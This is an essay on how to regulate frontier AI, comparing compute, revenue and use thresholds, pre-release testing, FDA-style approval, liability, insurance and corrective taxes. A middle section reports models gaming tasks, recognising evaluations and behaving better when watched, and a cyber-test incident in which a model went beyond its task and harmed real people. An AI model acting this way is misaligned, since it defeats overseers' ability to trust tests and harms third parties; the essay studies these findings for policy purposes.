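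Anton Leicht's *AI Is Not A Product* also argues for rules that apply to companies, but starts by criticizing product regulation. Regulators usually judge a new product by its harms, such as by asking whether e-cigarettes are healthier than ordinary ones. Leicht thinks this fails for AI because the same abilities produce both the benefits and the harms. The knowledge and teaching skill that make a model a good tutor can also help a criminal. Each field's regulator would see only the harms in its own field, and a developer's liability is not reduced by the good its model has done for other people.

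Autonomous agents add to the difficulty. Under product rules, the user is responsible for misuse and the developer for faults in normal use, but harm caused by an agent acting on vague instructions from several people may be neither. Leicht also argues that product rules miss models that a company only uses internally, and harms that build up across many products, as smartphones may have harmed teenagers' mental health. He therefore proposes regulating what goes into AI, including the companies and their computing power, and accepts that some preventable scams and crimes will happen.

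This argument challenges outcome-based rules as much as product licences, but parts of it go too far. The point about liability holds for strict liability, under which a developer pays however careful it was. Under a duty of reasonable care, a court can consider the burden of a precaution, including the benefits that users would have lost. The smartphone example does not support Leicht's own proposal either, since supervising Apple's research spending would hardly have protected teenagers. The point about internal use is stronger, although Andrš (2026) notes in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the EU's Act may cover models that companies never release.

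### Regulating the use

Supporters of use-based rules reply that such rules spare developers and address harm where it happens. A bank that unfairly refuses a loan does the same damage whether its model took 10^20 or 10^26 operations to train. None of the compute or spending thresholds would cover a bank with a small model.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's main counterexample is HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators seriously considered until March 2025. It would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI that could materially affect a person's access to work, insurance and other services. They argue that an employer might have needed both documents to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm determines who sees the advertisement. Their example is a small business, which they say the bill exempted, but a larger employer would have had the same problem. This is a good argument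 against requiring paperwork for every use, but a weak one against a law that forbids discrimination in hiring, with or without AI.

Their other objection, which is harder to answer, is that a rule for users punishes the victim when a model deceives or blackmails the person using it. The fault arose in training, and the user could not see or correct it.

### Two firms as a test

Suppose a firm with thirty people and $5 million in revenue downloads a model that took 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train. The firm uses another 10^24 operations to make the model expert at breaking into networks, then sells access to it. Suppose also that a retailer with $50 billion in revenue spends $2 billion a year on general-purpose AI research and trains its own model of the same size. The retailer uses this model to answer customers' questions, and thorough tests find no dangerous abilities.

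| Line | Small firm, dangerous model | Large firm, harmless model |
|---|---|---|
| EU compute line | Probably missed | Covered unless the retailer rebuts the presumption |
| SB 53 and RAISE | Missed | Covered in full |
| Measured capability | Covered if someone tests the model | Not covered |
| $1 billion of research spending | Missed | Covered |
| Use | Covers customers who break into networks | Covers sensitive uses, such as hiring |

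In Europe, the European Commission's *General FAQ* says that a firm that modifies a model normally takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. Here that would be 4 × 10^25 operations, forty times what the small firm used. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* describes the one-third test as indicative, so the Commission might still argue that a change this dangerous makes the firm a provider. In California and New York, the model probably still counts as a frontier model, because the definition includes the original training run. But a "frontier developer" must itself have used, or intend to use, enough computing power to meet that definition, so the firm appears not to have even the lighter duties.

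The thresholds that are easiest to check all leave out small firms. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer if dangerous abilities spread widely. They put more hope in protecting critical infrastructure than in strict limits on possessing models, which they think would threaten personal liberty.

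Covering the retailer by mistake is a smaller problem, but how much harm it does depends on the rule. If the law requires only a published safety plan, the retailer wastes some of its lawyers' time. If it requires a licence, the retailer may wait months for permission to release a harmless model. A rough threshold based on compute or company size is therefore easier to justify for disclosure duties than for licences.

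To cover a small firm with a highly capable model, a regulator needs the power to designate models based on their capabilities, regardless of the developer's size. The EU has this power but no revenue test to exempt small companies with harmless models, while California and New York have a revenue test but no power to designate.

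## What tests before release can show

Officials who designate or license a model because of its capabilities need evidence of what it can do and how it behaves. Before release, almost all of that evidence comes from tests, so the reliability of a licence depends on the quality of those tests.

### What a test measures

A capability test measures whether a model can do something dangerous, such as break into a network. Frontier models now work through long tasks using tools and software that tracks their progress, so the result depends on this equipment as well as the model. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites an experiment by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. When the institute raised the token budget for simulated cyberattacks from 10 million to 100 million, performance improved by up to 59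 per cent and was still improving at the larger budget. A test score is therefore only a lower bound on what a model can do, since a criminal gang with more money or better software might get more out of the same model.

Scores can also be too high. METR, a research organisation, first estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Reviewers then found that some of the model's successes came from exploiting flaws in the tasks or the scoring. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

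A safeguard test measures how hard it is to bypass a model's protections, such as its refusals and filters. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time UK AISI's experts needed to find a general way past a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between generations of models, but every system they tested could still be bypassed in some way. Needing several hours of expert work will deter a casual attacker but probably not a well-funded criminal group, so a licensing authority would have to specify which attackers the safeguards must stop.

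A behavioural test measures what a model tends to do when nobody has asked it to cause harm, such as whether it deceives its user or exceeds its instructions. Behaviour can differ from ability, since a model may be able to attack a network but never do so unprompted. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes current measurements of both as unreliable. It mentions error-prone models that scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable ones, so some of their faults appeared only in use.

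All these tests examine a model as it is on one day, with the tools that exist then. Customers may later train it further, connect it to new software or combine it with other models. Developers can try to cover these changes in a safety case, the documented argument that ControlAI would require. However, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that a safety case cannot rule out unknown risks and may create a false sense of safety.

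### The comparison with drugs

Supporters of licensing often point to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In spring 2026 Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House's National Economic Council, suggested vetting new models "just like an FDA drug", according to Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026). The most careful study of the comparison is Carpenter and Ezell's *An FDA for AI?* (2024). Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, has written a history of the agency.

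Carpenter and Ezell use the term "approval regulation" for the FDA's method, in which the regulator makes a firm run tests before a later step, such as selling a product, and uses the data to decide whether to allow that step. Firms follow the agency's testing rules because they need its approval, and they test more than they otherwise would because the agency probably has a higher standard than they do. A firm with other products in development also has reason to stay on good terms with the agency. That incentive should apply to AI developers, who release new models often and earn much of their money from the latest ones.

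It also helps that few companies can afford to train a frontier model, and that a large training run uses so much computing power that cloud providers may notice one a developer has not reported. Carpenter and Ezell warn that cheaper training could bring in many smaller developers, which would be harder to observe and less able to carry out rigorous tests.

The comparison with drug approval works less well for the product itself. A drug is a single molecule, so a regulator can combine results from thousands of patients who took it. A customer can change a model by training it further or adding software around it, and evidence about the original may not apply to the altered version. A failed drug can also be stored without much harm, but an unreleased model is worth stealing. For this reason Carpenter and Ezell, like Anderljung and colleagues, ask whether approval should begin before large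 training runs.

The bigger difficulty is that nobody can estimate how likely an AI catastrophe is. Drug regulators know most of what can go wrong. They look for liver damage, for example, because many drugs strain the liver, and trials produce enough cases to estimate how often it happens. The economist Frank Knight distinguished risks with known probabilities from events that people can list but cannot assign probabilities to. Carpenter and Ezell think AI may be harder still because people have not yet imagined some of the possible harms. They cite the stress tests that supervisors ran before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

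Harm from AI may also spread to people who never used the model and to countries that never approved it. International agreement on minimum standards would therefore be much more important than it is for drugs. Drug regulation offers an encouraging precedent, since European rules were once laxer than American ones but became stricter over time instead of starting a race to the bottom.

Even drug regulators struggle to make firms finish their tests. One study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008 found that five years later, manufacturers had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further research. Close supervision can also take many people. American government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, and no country has anything comparable for frontier AI.

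Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the conditions for approval regulation may not exist yet, but they would keep it as an option. In the meantime, governments could learn from registration, reporting requirements and incident reports, while researchers improve and standardise the tests. American drug regulation also developed in stages. A 1906 law let the government inspect drugs and remove them from the market. The government began reviewing drugs before sale in the 1930s and required proof of effectiveness from 1962.

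Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that this gradual approach is weak against the worst AI risks, which may leave no chance to learn from the first disaster and so may justify stricter rules from the start. They also warn against the opposite mistake of choosing the most restrictive rule because somebody can imagine AI ending the world. A regulator therefore needs some way to compare the two kinds of error.

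### A worked example of testing errors

In an invented example, developers submit 1,000 models, of which 10 are dangerous. A test flags 80 per cent of the dangerous models and 5 per cent of the safe ones, and the authority blocks every flagged model.

| | Blocked | Released |
|---|---|---|
| 10 dangerous models | 8 | 2 |
| 990 safe models | about 50 | about 940 |

Although the test looks accurate, only about one in seven of the models it blocks is dangerous. Only 1 per cent of all models are dangerous, so even a small error rate among the safe ones produces many wrongful blocks. Passing the test lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 1 per cent to about 0.2 per cent.

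Whether blocking is worthwhile depends on the harm it averts for each dangerous model, H, and the cost of each wrongful block, C. The benefit exceeds the cost if

8 × H > 50 × C

so H must be more than about six times C. If a wrongful block costs $100 million in lost sales and benefits to users, the authority must avert more than about $600 million of harm for each dangerous model it stops. A model that could shut down hospitals across a country might pass that mark. A model that sometimes gives bad tax advice probably would not.

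The answer depends heavily on how rare dangerous models are. If only one model in 1,000 is dangerous, H has to be about 62 times C. Critics of licensing can reasonably object that most proposals never estimate this number. Supporters can reply that a pandemic would do far more harm than 62 wrongful blocks.

The authority could also retest the roughly 58 flagged models and block only those that fail again. If the second test had the same error rates, the authority would block about six dangerous models and only two or three safe ones. The other safe models would be delayed by some weeks, and one or two more dangerous models would reach the market. But this calculation assumes that errors on the two tests are independent. If a dangerous model passes the second test for the same reason that another passed the first, repeating the test adds little.

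H is also smaller than it first appears, because a refusal may avert the harm only until a competitor releases a similar model.

### Models that recognise tests

An 80 per cent detection rate is useful only if dangerous models behave in tests as they do elsewhere, which has become harder to assume. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), says that in 96 per cent of runs in one pre-release test behind UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Chow's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of evaluation to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

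A model's ability to recognise a test matters only if it changes the model's behaviour, and the evidence on whether it does is mixed. Anthropic examined the internal activity of Mythos 5.2 during automated audits and found that awareness of a test appeared to shape a concrete choice in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with between 32 and 36 per cent for three earlier models. The pseudonymous writer cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much. Without such an estimate, a regulator cannot tell how far to discount a good result.

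A small experiment suggests that the discount could be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, another pseudonymous researcher, peralice (2026), gave Anthropic's Fable 5.2 a task that it could complete by cheating. The model cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when one added sentence told it that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same sentence hardly affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 per cent of runs without it and 53 per cent with it. The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

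By contrast, all six models in an OpenAI study did worse in safety tests than in similar situations in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how the models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in both settings. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for made a large one, and a false description of the purpose had the opposite effect to a true one. Some models may therefore have failed because they misunderstood what the testers wanted. In the worked example, such misunderstandings would add to the 50 wrongful blocks, whereas a dangerous model that behaved well because it recognised the test would add to the two that get through. If recognition cut the detection rate from 80 to 40 per cent, six dangerous models would get through and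 H would have to be about twelve times C.

Outside testers already treat good results with caution. Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly when it had reason to think that a high score could block its release. The model still answered correctly, but in 52 per cent of the samples Apollo found signs that the model suspected a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend). *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that evaluation awareness was also METR's main concern with Anthropic's assessment of Opus 4.6, and that METR was uncertain whether to accept that the model could not hide misaligned goals.

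A bad result is harder to dismiss, as an accident at UK AISI showed in July 2026. The institute had asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network and had given it internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organisations.

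One possible excuse is that the model thought everything was a simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, repeated the test in simulated settings and found that the model often did reason this way, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They advise testers to count bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This seems right, because an agent that invents reasons to think its victims are unreal is also dangerous outside the laboratory.

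XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better, but that UK AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether improved training or awareness of the test explains this. An authority deciding whether to license one of those models would have to decide which explanation to accept.

The accident also led UK AISI to pause its highest-risk cyber evaluations, tighten controls on internet access and add real-time monitoring. It could resume most of its work by 1 October, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). If licences had depended on those evaluations, the pause could have delayed every developer waiting for one.

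### Forecasting behaviour in ordinary use

Developers can make tests more like real use by building them from real conversations. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists this method, called simulated deployment, alongside fixed tests and audits. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes how testers take the opening parts of existing conversations, let the new model continue them and count how often it misbehaves. The developer can publish the expected rate before release and compare it with what users later encounter. Independent auditors could start with public collections of conversations, though these represent a company's real traffic less well than its private records.

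A forecast that others can check is better than a certificate because it would let regulators learn over time which developers' tests deserve trust. A developer that repeatedly underestimated misbehaviour could face closer scrutiny at its next release.

The method is much weaker for rare events. If testers see no misbehaviour in 3,000 representative conversations, they can be 95 per cent confident only that the true rate is below about one in 1,000. At that rate, a model that has a million conversations a day could misbehave in 1,000 of them. To lower the limit to one in a million, testers would need about three million conversations without misbehaviour. Past conversations also contain few examples of what people will attempt once a more capable model makes it possible.

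### Stoica's case against certification

This last problem is central to *We don't imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime* (Stoica, 2026), the Fortune essay that compares AI with driving and medicine. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argues that the harm an AI system does depends on its task, its tools and its context, so a regulator certifying it in advance would have to anticipate every harmful combination. The number of combinations grows very quickly. If an agent may or may not have each of 20 tools, there are more than a million possible sets of tools, even before counting the tasks it might use them for.

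Stoica criticises the European Union's AI Act for requiring the developer of a high-risk system to show that it meets the Act's requirements for an intended purpose defined in advance, when a general agent may do work that nobody anticipated. He would keep testing before release as a baseline but put most of the effort into continuous, independent assessment of systems in use, under what he calls an AI safety management system. He is the executive chairman of Arena, a company that ranks models by users' votes, so he may have a commercial interest in evaluation after release.

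His argument is strong against any certificate that declares a general-purpose model safe, but the comparison in his title is weaker. Societies do not imprison people for being capable of crime, but they do restrict some dangerous capabilities before anyone misuses them. For example, people who hold certain germs and toxins must register. Time and effort also limit how much crime one person can commit, while a developer can run thousands of copies of a model.

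A licensing authority could limit its tests to a few abilities that would be dangerous in almost any context. Just Security's article makes this case for hacking, where the result is relatively objective because testers can check whether the model exploits a real software flaw. President Trump's order of June 2026, which set up the voluntary review of up to 30 days, tells the National Security Agency and other bodies to develop a classified benchmark for such abilities and a threshold for review. The Just Security article, whose author works for a proponent of FDA-style review, concedes that the drug analogy is imperfect and that tests for help with biological weapons are more contested.

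In one of Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.2, participants had 16 hours to work on a scientific scenario with the model's help (quoted in Mowshowitz 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). For a scenario about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants thought they could not have finished in that time without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with the earlier Opus 5.5. But no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic that the model remained below the company's next threshold for biological risk, but complains that Anthropic has not made clear what result would have crossed it.

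Testers can measure some of the help a model gives with building a biological weapon, but they cannot easily use that to estimate the risk of an attack. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities, risks and safeguards* notes substantial uncertainty about how much these abilities raise the real danger, since building such a weapon involves practical obstacles that a model may not remove. An official who set a pass mark for biology tests today should acknowledge that it reflects a judgement about acceptable risk.

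Tests give much better evidence that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. If a model breaks into a realistic network, testers know it can do so without having to predict how it will be used, but a model that fails may succeed next month with better tools or a larger budget. This favours licensing rules that restrict a model after testers find a specified ability over rules that require developers to prove it safe.

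If the real-world evidence Stoica wants showed that a model whose weights are already public helps people build weapons, that evidence would also come too late.

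## How outcome-based rules and liability work

Tests before release cannot show that a model is safe, so some people would rather hold its developer accountable for results. Under an outcome-based rule, a legislature or agency specifies a result and the firm chooses how to achieve it. Somebody then checks whether the firm has succeeded, which is the step that causes most of the problems. If the firm has failed, it is fined, ordered to fix the problem, or required to pay damages to the people harmed.

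### Standards, duties and two kinds of liability

Regulators call an outcome-based rule a performance standard. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2002) summarises a workshop where researchers and officials from a dozen American agencies compared their experience of such standards. In one example, a loose standard requires a railway to keep plants beside its tracks from becoming a fire hazard or blocking the view. A tight standard requires it to keep them at least three feet from the track. The railway knows exactly how to meet the tight standard, but three feet may be too little to prevent a fire in a dry summer.

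AI rules involve the same choice between loose and tight standards. A loose standard might forbid developers from giving criminals significant help with hacking, while a tight one might require a model to refuse 99.9 per cent of a fixed list of dangerous requests. An inspector could check compliance with the tight standard in an afternoon, but a developer could train a model to pass without making it much safer.

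A duty of care is looser than most performance standards, because a court decides after the event which steps were reasonable. Victims usually enforce it by suing for negligence. Under negligence, an injurer pays damages only if it took less care than the court considers due, whereas under strict liability it pays even if it was careful. Shavell (2008) notes in *Liability for Accidents* that negligence is the dominant rule and that strict liability applies mainly to especially dangerous activities, such as the use of explosives.

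In the example of the gang that shuts down a chain of hospitals, suppose the gang used stolen documents to pass the developer's customer identity checks. Under negligence, the hospitals lose if the court finds the checks reasonable. Under strict liability, they win if they can show that the model caused the damage. A regulator enforcing a performance standard could have fined the developer for weak checks before any attack.

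Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, describes the incentives with a short formula. If a firm spends x on care, the probability of an accident is p(x) and the harm is h, the total expected cost to society is

x + p(x) × h

Under strict liability, a firm pays for both its precautions and the harm from its accidents, so it chooses the level of care with the lowest total cost. A negligence rule leads to the same level if the court sets due care correctly, because a firm that spends less risks having to pay for the whole accident. But under negligence the court must determine the best level of care and what the firm did, while under strict liability it must establish only the harm and its cause.

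Negligence and strict liability also differ in how much risky activity they lead to. Under negligence, a careful firm owes nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it has too little reason to do less of the activity. Shavell says the same problem applies to any decision that courts find hard to include in the standard of care, such as decisions about research and development. This is a good argument for strict liability for frontier AI, because a court can judge whether a developer tested a model properly but would struggle to decide whether a reasonable company would have built the model at all.

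### When a regulator can measure results

Several participants in the 2002 workshop thought performance standards were better than prescribed methods in the vast majority of situations, though they admitted there was little evidence for this. Performance standards let firms look for the cheapest way to comply, and they can remain useful as technology changes. Remaining useful is especially important for AI, where a rule that prescribes a particular safeguard might be out of date within a year.

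The standards work best when an inspector can measure the result directly, for example with a monitor on a smokestack. Nobody can directly measure a nuclear power station's rate of meltdowns, so regulators rely on predictions from computer simulations. No simulation covers every possible sequence of events, and the firm that builds it may interpret the results generously. One participant called this "legitimate self-delusion". A regulator can prevent it by prescribing how the firm builds its simulation, but then the firm loses much of the freedom the standard was supposed to give it.

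Regulators can measure some of the harms from frontier AI but not others. An agency could measure how often a chatbot gives wrong tax advice and set a limit. To judge how likely a model is to help start a pandemic, it would have to rely on predictions from the developer's tests.

Regulators who try to prevent other rare disasters watch for early signs of trouble. For example, they track how many times a nuclear plant shuts down in a year, because a shutdown does no harm but may indicate a problem. Coglianese and colleagues describe an agency that rates firms on several indicators and asks a firm with two consecutive "risky" ratings to propose corrections. For an AI developer, the indicators might include attempted thefts of model weights or the time it takes to notice a customer misusing a model. This approach seems promising if someone can show that the indicators are related to the disaster.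 That may be harder for AI than for nuclear power, because engineers know a good deal about how a meltdown starts, but nobody has yet seen an AI catastrophe.

Some small firms can find it a burden to choose their own method and would prefer an official to tell them what to do. One compromise is an equivalency clause, which prescribes a method but lets a firm use another if it can show that the result is as good. An AI regulator could publish a list of accepted safeguards on these terms, so that a start-up could follow the list while a large laboratory could propose something better.

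Management-based rules suit cases where a regulator cannot measure the result or specify the right method. Coglianese and Lazer's *Management-Based Regulation* mentions their use in Australian workplace safety, American mines and British railways, which apparently borrowed little from one another. Regulators face both problems with catastrophic AI risk, which is a good reason for California and New York to require safety plans from large developers. However, an inspector reading such a plan sees mostly what the firm intends to do.

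### New Zealand's leaking buildings

New Zealand replaced its detailed building rules with a performance-based code that came into force on 1 January 1993. The code required walls to keep out water that could cause damage, but let builders decide how. According to Layton in *Regulating the Building Industry*, the government hoped to improve the economy by encouraging innovation and efficiency in construction. Advocates of outcome-based rules for AI make the same argument.

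Many builders chose a newer style of house with a smooth, continuous outer skin over a timber frame. Often there was no gap behind the skin for water to drain through, and the timber was not treated against rot. Rain got in around windows and joints and could not get out. A new house could look dry to an inspector even though its frame would rot over the following years.

PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated the resulting liability at NZ$11.3 billion, about 6 per cent of New Zealand's annual output, according to *Weathertight buildings* (Zuccollo and Hensen, 2012). Some estimates were far higher. Zuccollo and Hensen write that many people regard the case as a classic example of how not to carry out performance-based regulation.

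The requirement that houses stay dry was sensible, but nobody learned quickly enough that the new designs did not meet it. *Weathertight Buildings and Performance Based Regulation* blames weak feedback from the local authorities that applied the code. It also finds that insurance and the courts did little to identify the main causes of the leaks or put a price on them. According to the paper, the reformers had underestimated the uncertainty about what builders would do under an untried system, which is different from a risk that can be assessed.

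Liability came too late to help much. By the time owners discovered the rot, many of the companies that had built their homes no longer existed, and owners often sued local councils instead. Liability also does little to deter a builder who expects to close the company before the walls fail.

In 2004 the government introduced a new system rather than returning to the old one. According to *Enhancing Performance-Based Regulation*, the new system was more conservative but still performance-based. The case is therefore much stronger evidence against relying on results that take years to appear, especially when firms are trying new methods, than against performance standards in general. AI could produce a similar delay. If a coding model adds the same subtle flaw to thousands of programs, customers will be satisfied because the software works, and may learn of the flaw only when somebody exploits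 it.

### Volkswagen's emissions tests

American law limited the nitrogen oxides in a car's exhaust and let manufacturers decide how to stay within the limit. Regulators did not have to wait years for a result, because a laboratory could measure the exhaust while the car ran on rollers. In September 2015 the Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of cheating on the test with software in its diesel cars. The software detected the test from signs such as steering-wheel movement and the pattern of speeds. It ran the emission controls fully during the test and cut them back on the road, where some cars produced up to 40 times the permitted amount. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

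*The Mirage of Performance Based Regulations*, a research summary by the compliance software company Nimonik, attributes the scandal to a conflict between strict limits, the constraints of diesel engineering and the market. Because the rules let engineers choose their method, those who could not find an affordable way to meet the limit could choose a dishonest one. The research also covers a very similar scandal over truck engines in the 1990s, so regulators had some warning.

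Researchers exposed Volkswagen's emissions cheating by fitting cars with portable instruments and driving them on ordinary roads. The company later pleaded guilty to criminal charges and paid billions of dollars. The law already allowed large penalties, but they could deter the company only if it expected to be caught.

Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software on purpose, and investigators could look for the people who had approved it. An AI model can similarly recognise safety tests, but it may have learned in training to behave differently in them without anyone at the company intending it. A ban on cheating would therefore be less useful for AI than measuring behaviour in ordinary use.

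### Shavell's four factors

Neither scandal shows whether a government should regulate a risk in advance or leave it to the courts. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1983; published in the Journal of Legal Studies in 1984) compares the two using four factors: who knows more about the risk, whether the firm can pay for the harm, whether anyone will sue, and what each system costs to run.

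Developers know their own models better than officials do, which is usually a reason to prefer liability. That reason is weaker when officials have information that developers lack. For example, an intelligence agency might know that a hostile government is trying to steal a particular model, while the developer underestimates the danger.

Regulation has an advantage over liability when the possible harm is so large that a firm could not pay for it. Courts cannot collect more than a firm has, so a firm with few assets has too little reason to be careful. Economists call such a firm "judgment-proof". A safety rule works even on a poor firm, as long as the regulator can inspect the firm and stop it from operating.

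The chance of a lawsuit also matters, because some victims never find out who harmed them and others lose too little to make suing worthwhile. AI makes it harder to trace the cause of harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers, application builders, deployers and users may share responsibility, and that outsiders lack full information about how companies manage risk. In the hospital example, the gang may have used three models and written some of the code itself.

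Liability can cost less to administer than regulation because most of the expense arises only after harm, while a regulator must also inspect firms that never hurt anyone. But each case is expensive. Shavell cites estimates that lawsuits cost a dollar or more for every dollar victims receive. This is a serious objection to using courts for millions of small complaints about chatbots, but a minor one when the harm could reach $100 billion.

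Shavell thought that existing law broadly followed these factors, leaving ordinary accidents to liability and regulating serious hazards to health and the environment. On this reasoning, most everyday harms from AI should be left to liability. Catastrophic harms need some form of regulation, unless developers can pay for them and expect to do so.

### The arithmetic of a $300 million precaution

In Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, a firm chooses its level of care x to minimise

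x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

This adds two variables to the earlier formula: q, the probability that victims sue successfully, and y, the firm's assets. If victims win, the firm pays for the harm, up to y.

Suppose a developer can spend $300 million a year on a precaution that reduces the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The expected saving to society is 0.005 × $100 billion, or $500 million a year, so the precaution is worth its cost. Under strict liability, developers in different positions would save the following amounts.

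| Developer | Most it can lose | Chance of suit | Expected saving | Takes the precaution? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solvent, always sued | $100 billion | 100% | $500 million | Yes |
| Smaller, always sued | $20 billion | 100% | $100 million | No |
| Solvent, often escapes | $100 billion | 50% | $250 million | No |
| Smaller, often escapes | $20 billion | 50% | $50 million | No |

Three of the four developers decline the precaution, although none has misjudged the risk. If victims always sue, the precaution pays for itself only when the developer has at least $60 billion to lose. If the developer can pay damages in full, the chance of a successful suit must be at least 60 per cent for the precaution to be worth its cost.

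A negligence rule could work better here. Suppose a court would hold a developer liable for the whole disaster if it had skipped the precaution, and for nothing if it had taken it. The solvent developer that escapes half of all suits would then face expected liability of 0.01 × 0.5 × $100 billion, or $500 million, if it skipped the precaution, so it would spend the $300 million instead. The developer with $20 billion would still skip the precaution, because its expected liability would be only $200 million.

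This advantage depends on the court knowing that a careful developer would have taken the precaution, which is hard to establish in a field with few settled standards. Victims may also have to show that the developer's carelessness probably caused the disaster. Because the precaution prevents only half of such disasters, a court could decide that they haven't shown this.

A regulator could order all four developers to take the precaution, whatever their assets or chance of escaping a lawsuit. But in Shavell's model the regulator cannot tell how dangerous each firm is, so it must set one standard for all of them based on the average. Suppose that half of all developers could cause a $100 billion disaster and the other half only a $10 billion one. The average harm is $55 billion, so the precaution saves an average of $275 million, which is less than it costs. The regulator would not require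 it, even though it would clearly be worth the cost for the dangerous half. This is a strong argument for testing models' capabilities, because even imperfect tests would let the regulator set a higher standard for the dangerous half.

### Punitive damages, insurance and taxes

If an injurer sometimes escapes liability, a court can award higher damages when it is held liable. Shavell shows that damages equal to the harm, h, divided by the probability of being held liable, q, restore the right incentive. With an even chance of escape, the court would award $200 billion for the $100 billion disaster, and the expected saving from the precaution would rise from $250 million to $500 million. But the developer must have $200 billion to lose. A developer with exactly $100 billion would still expect to save only $250 million, and the higher award would also make no difference to a developer with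 $20 billion. Punitive damages are therefore more useful for moderate harms, where developers can afford to pay several times the harm.

In principle, insurance could help developers that cannot pay. If the law required cover for the full $100 billion and the insurer charged exactly the expected loss, the precaution would lower the yearly premium from $1 billion to $500 million, enough to persuade even a small developer to take it. But that much cover would be hard to find. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, estimates that commercial insurance for a single company is limited to around $20 billion. At that limit, the precaution would lower the premium by only $100 million, which would not change the small developer's decision.

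Trout also asked which AI companies could pay a $20 billion judgment. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, but Trout doubted that most start-ups could and was unsure about OpenAI. The estimates for start-ups are already out of date. They put Anthropic's revenue at about $2 billion a year in mid-2025, but the company took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Fortune's report on a securities filing. But Anthropic was still making an operating loss, and a $100 billion judgment would be much harder to pay.

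Trout thinks the large companies' inability to pay distorts their incentives less than three other problems do. The companies are racing for customers, their competitors benefit from the safety research they fund, and their founders tend to be overconfident. Insurance might correct the overconfidence. A founder who thinks the yearly chance of the disaster is 0.1 per cent rather than 1 per cent, and that the precaution would halve it, would value the precaution at only $50 million, even if the company could pay for all the damage. An insurer that puts the chance at 1 per cent would charge accordingly, and the founder would see the difference in the premium.

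Insurers can also inspect their customers, or refuse to cover those that ignore advice. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers who regularly inspect power stations, and it adjusts premiums according to what they find. But an insured company has less to lose from an accident and may become careless. Trout finds that insurance reduces harm most reliably when it covers rare disasters, whose victims are not the company's customers, and when the insurer specialises in one industry.

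Ordinary insurers avoid those risks. Existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. Insurers also have a poor record with dangers nobody has thought of. They priced nuclear accidents fairly well, but the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the business closures of the COVID-19 pandemic surprised them. Trout fairly replies that markets and governments also failed to foresee these events, but a premium for AI catastrophes would still be partly a guess.

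Trout proposes a law requiring AI developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a single specialised insurer that they own together. A developer could not meet the requirement by insuring itself through a subsidiary. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which did not fund the research but might benefit from such a law. If only one company offered the required insurance, the plan would resemble licensing, because that company could stop a developer from operating by refusing to cover it. The other developers, as part-owners of the insurer, may have commercial reasons to want this.

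A tax on expected harm avoids the shortage of cover. The developer with $20 billion can easily pay $1 billion a year, or $500 million if it takes the precaution, and the saving is enough to make it take the precaution. But the government must estimate the probability of the disaster to set the tax, whereas a court can wait to see whether the disaster happens. Partly for this reason, Shavell (2011), in *Corrective Taxation versus Liability*, would impose full liability and add a tax only to make up for the suits that nobody brings. For the solvent developer that escapes half of the potential suits, liability would provide $250 million of the incentive and the tax the other $250 million.

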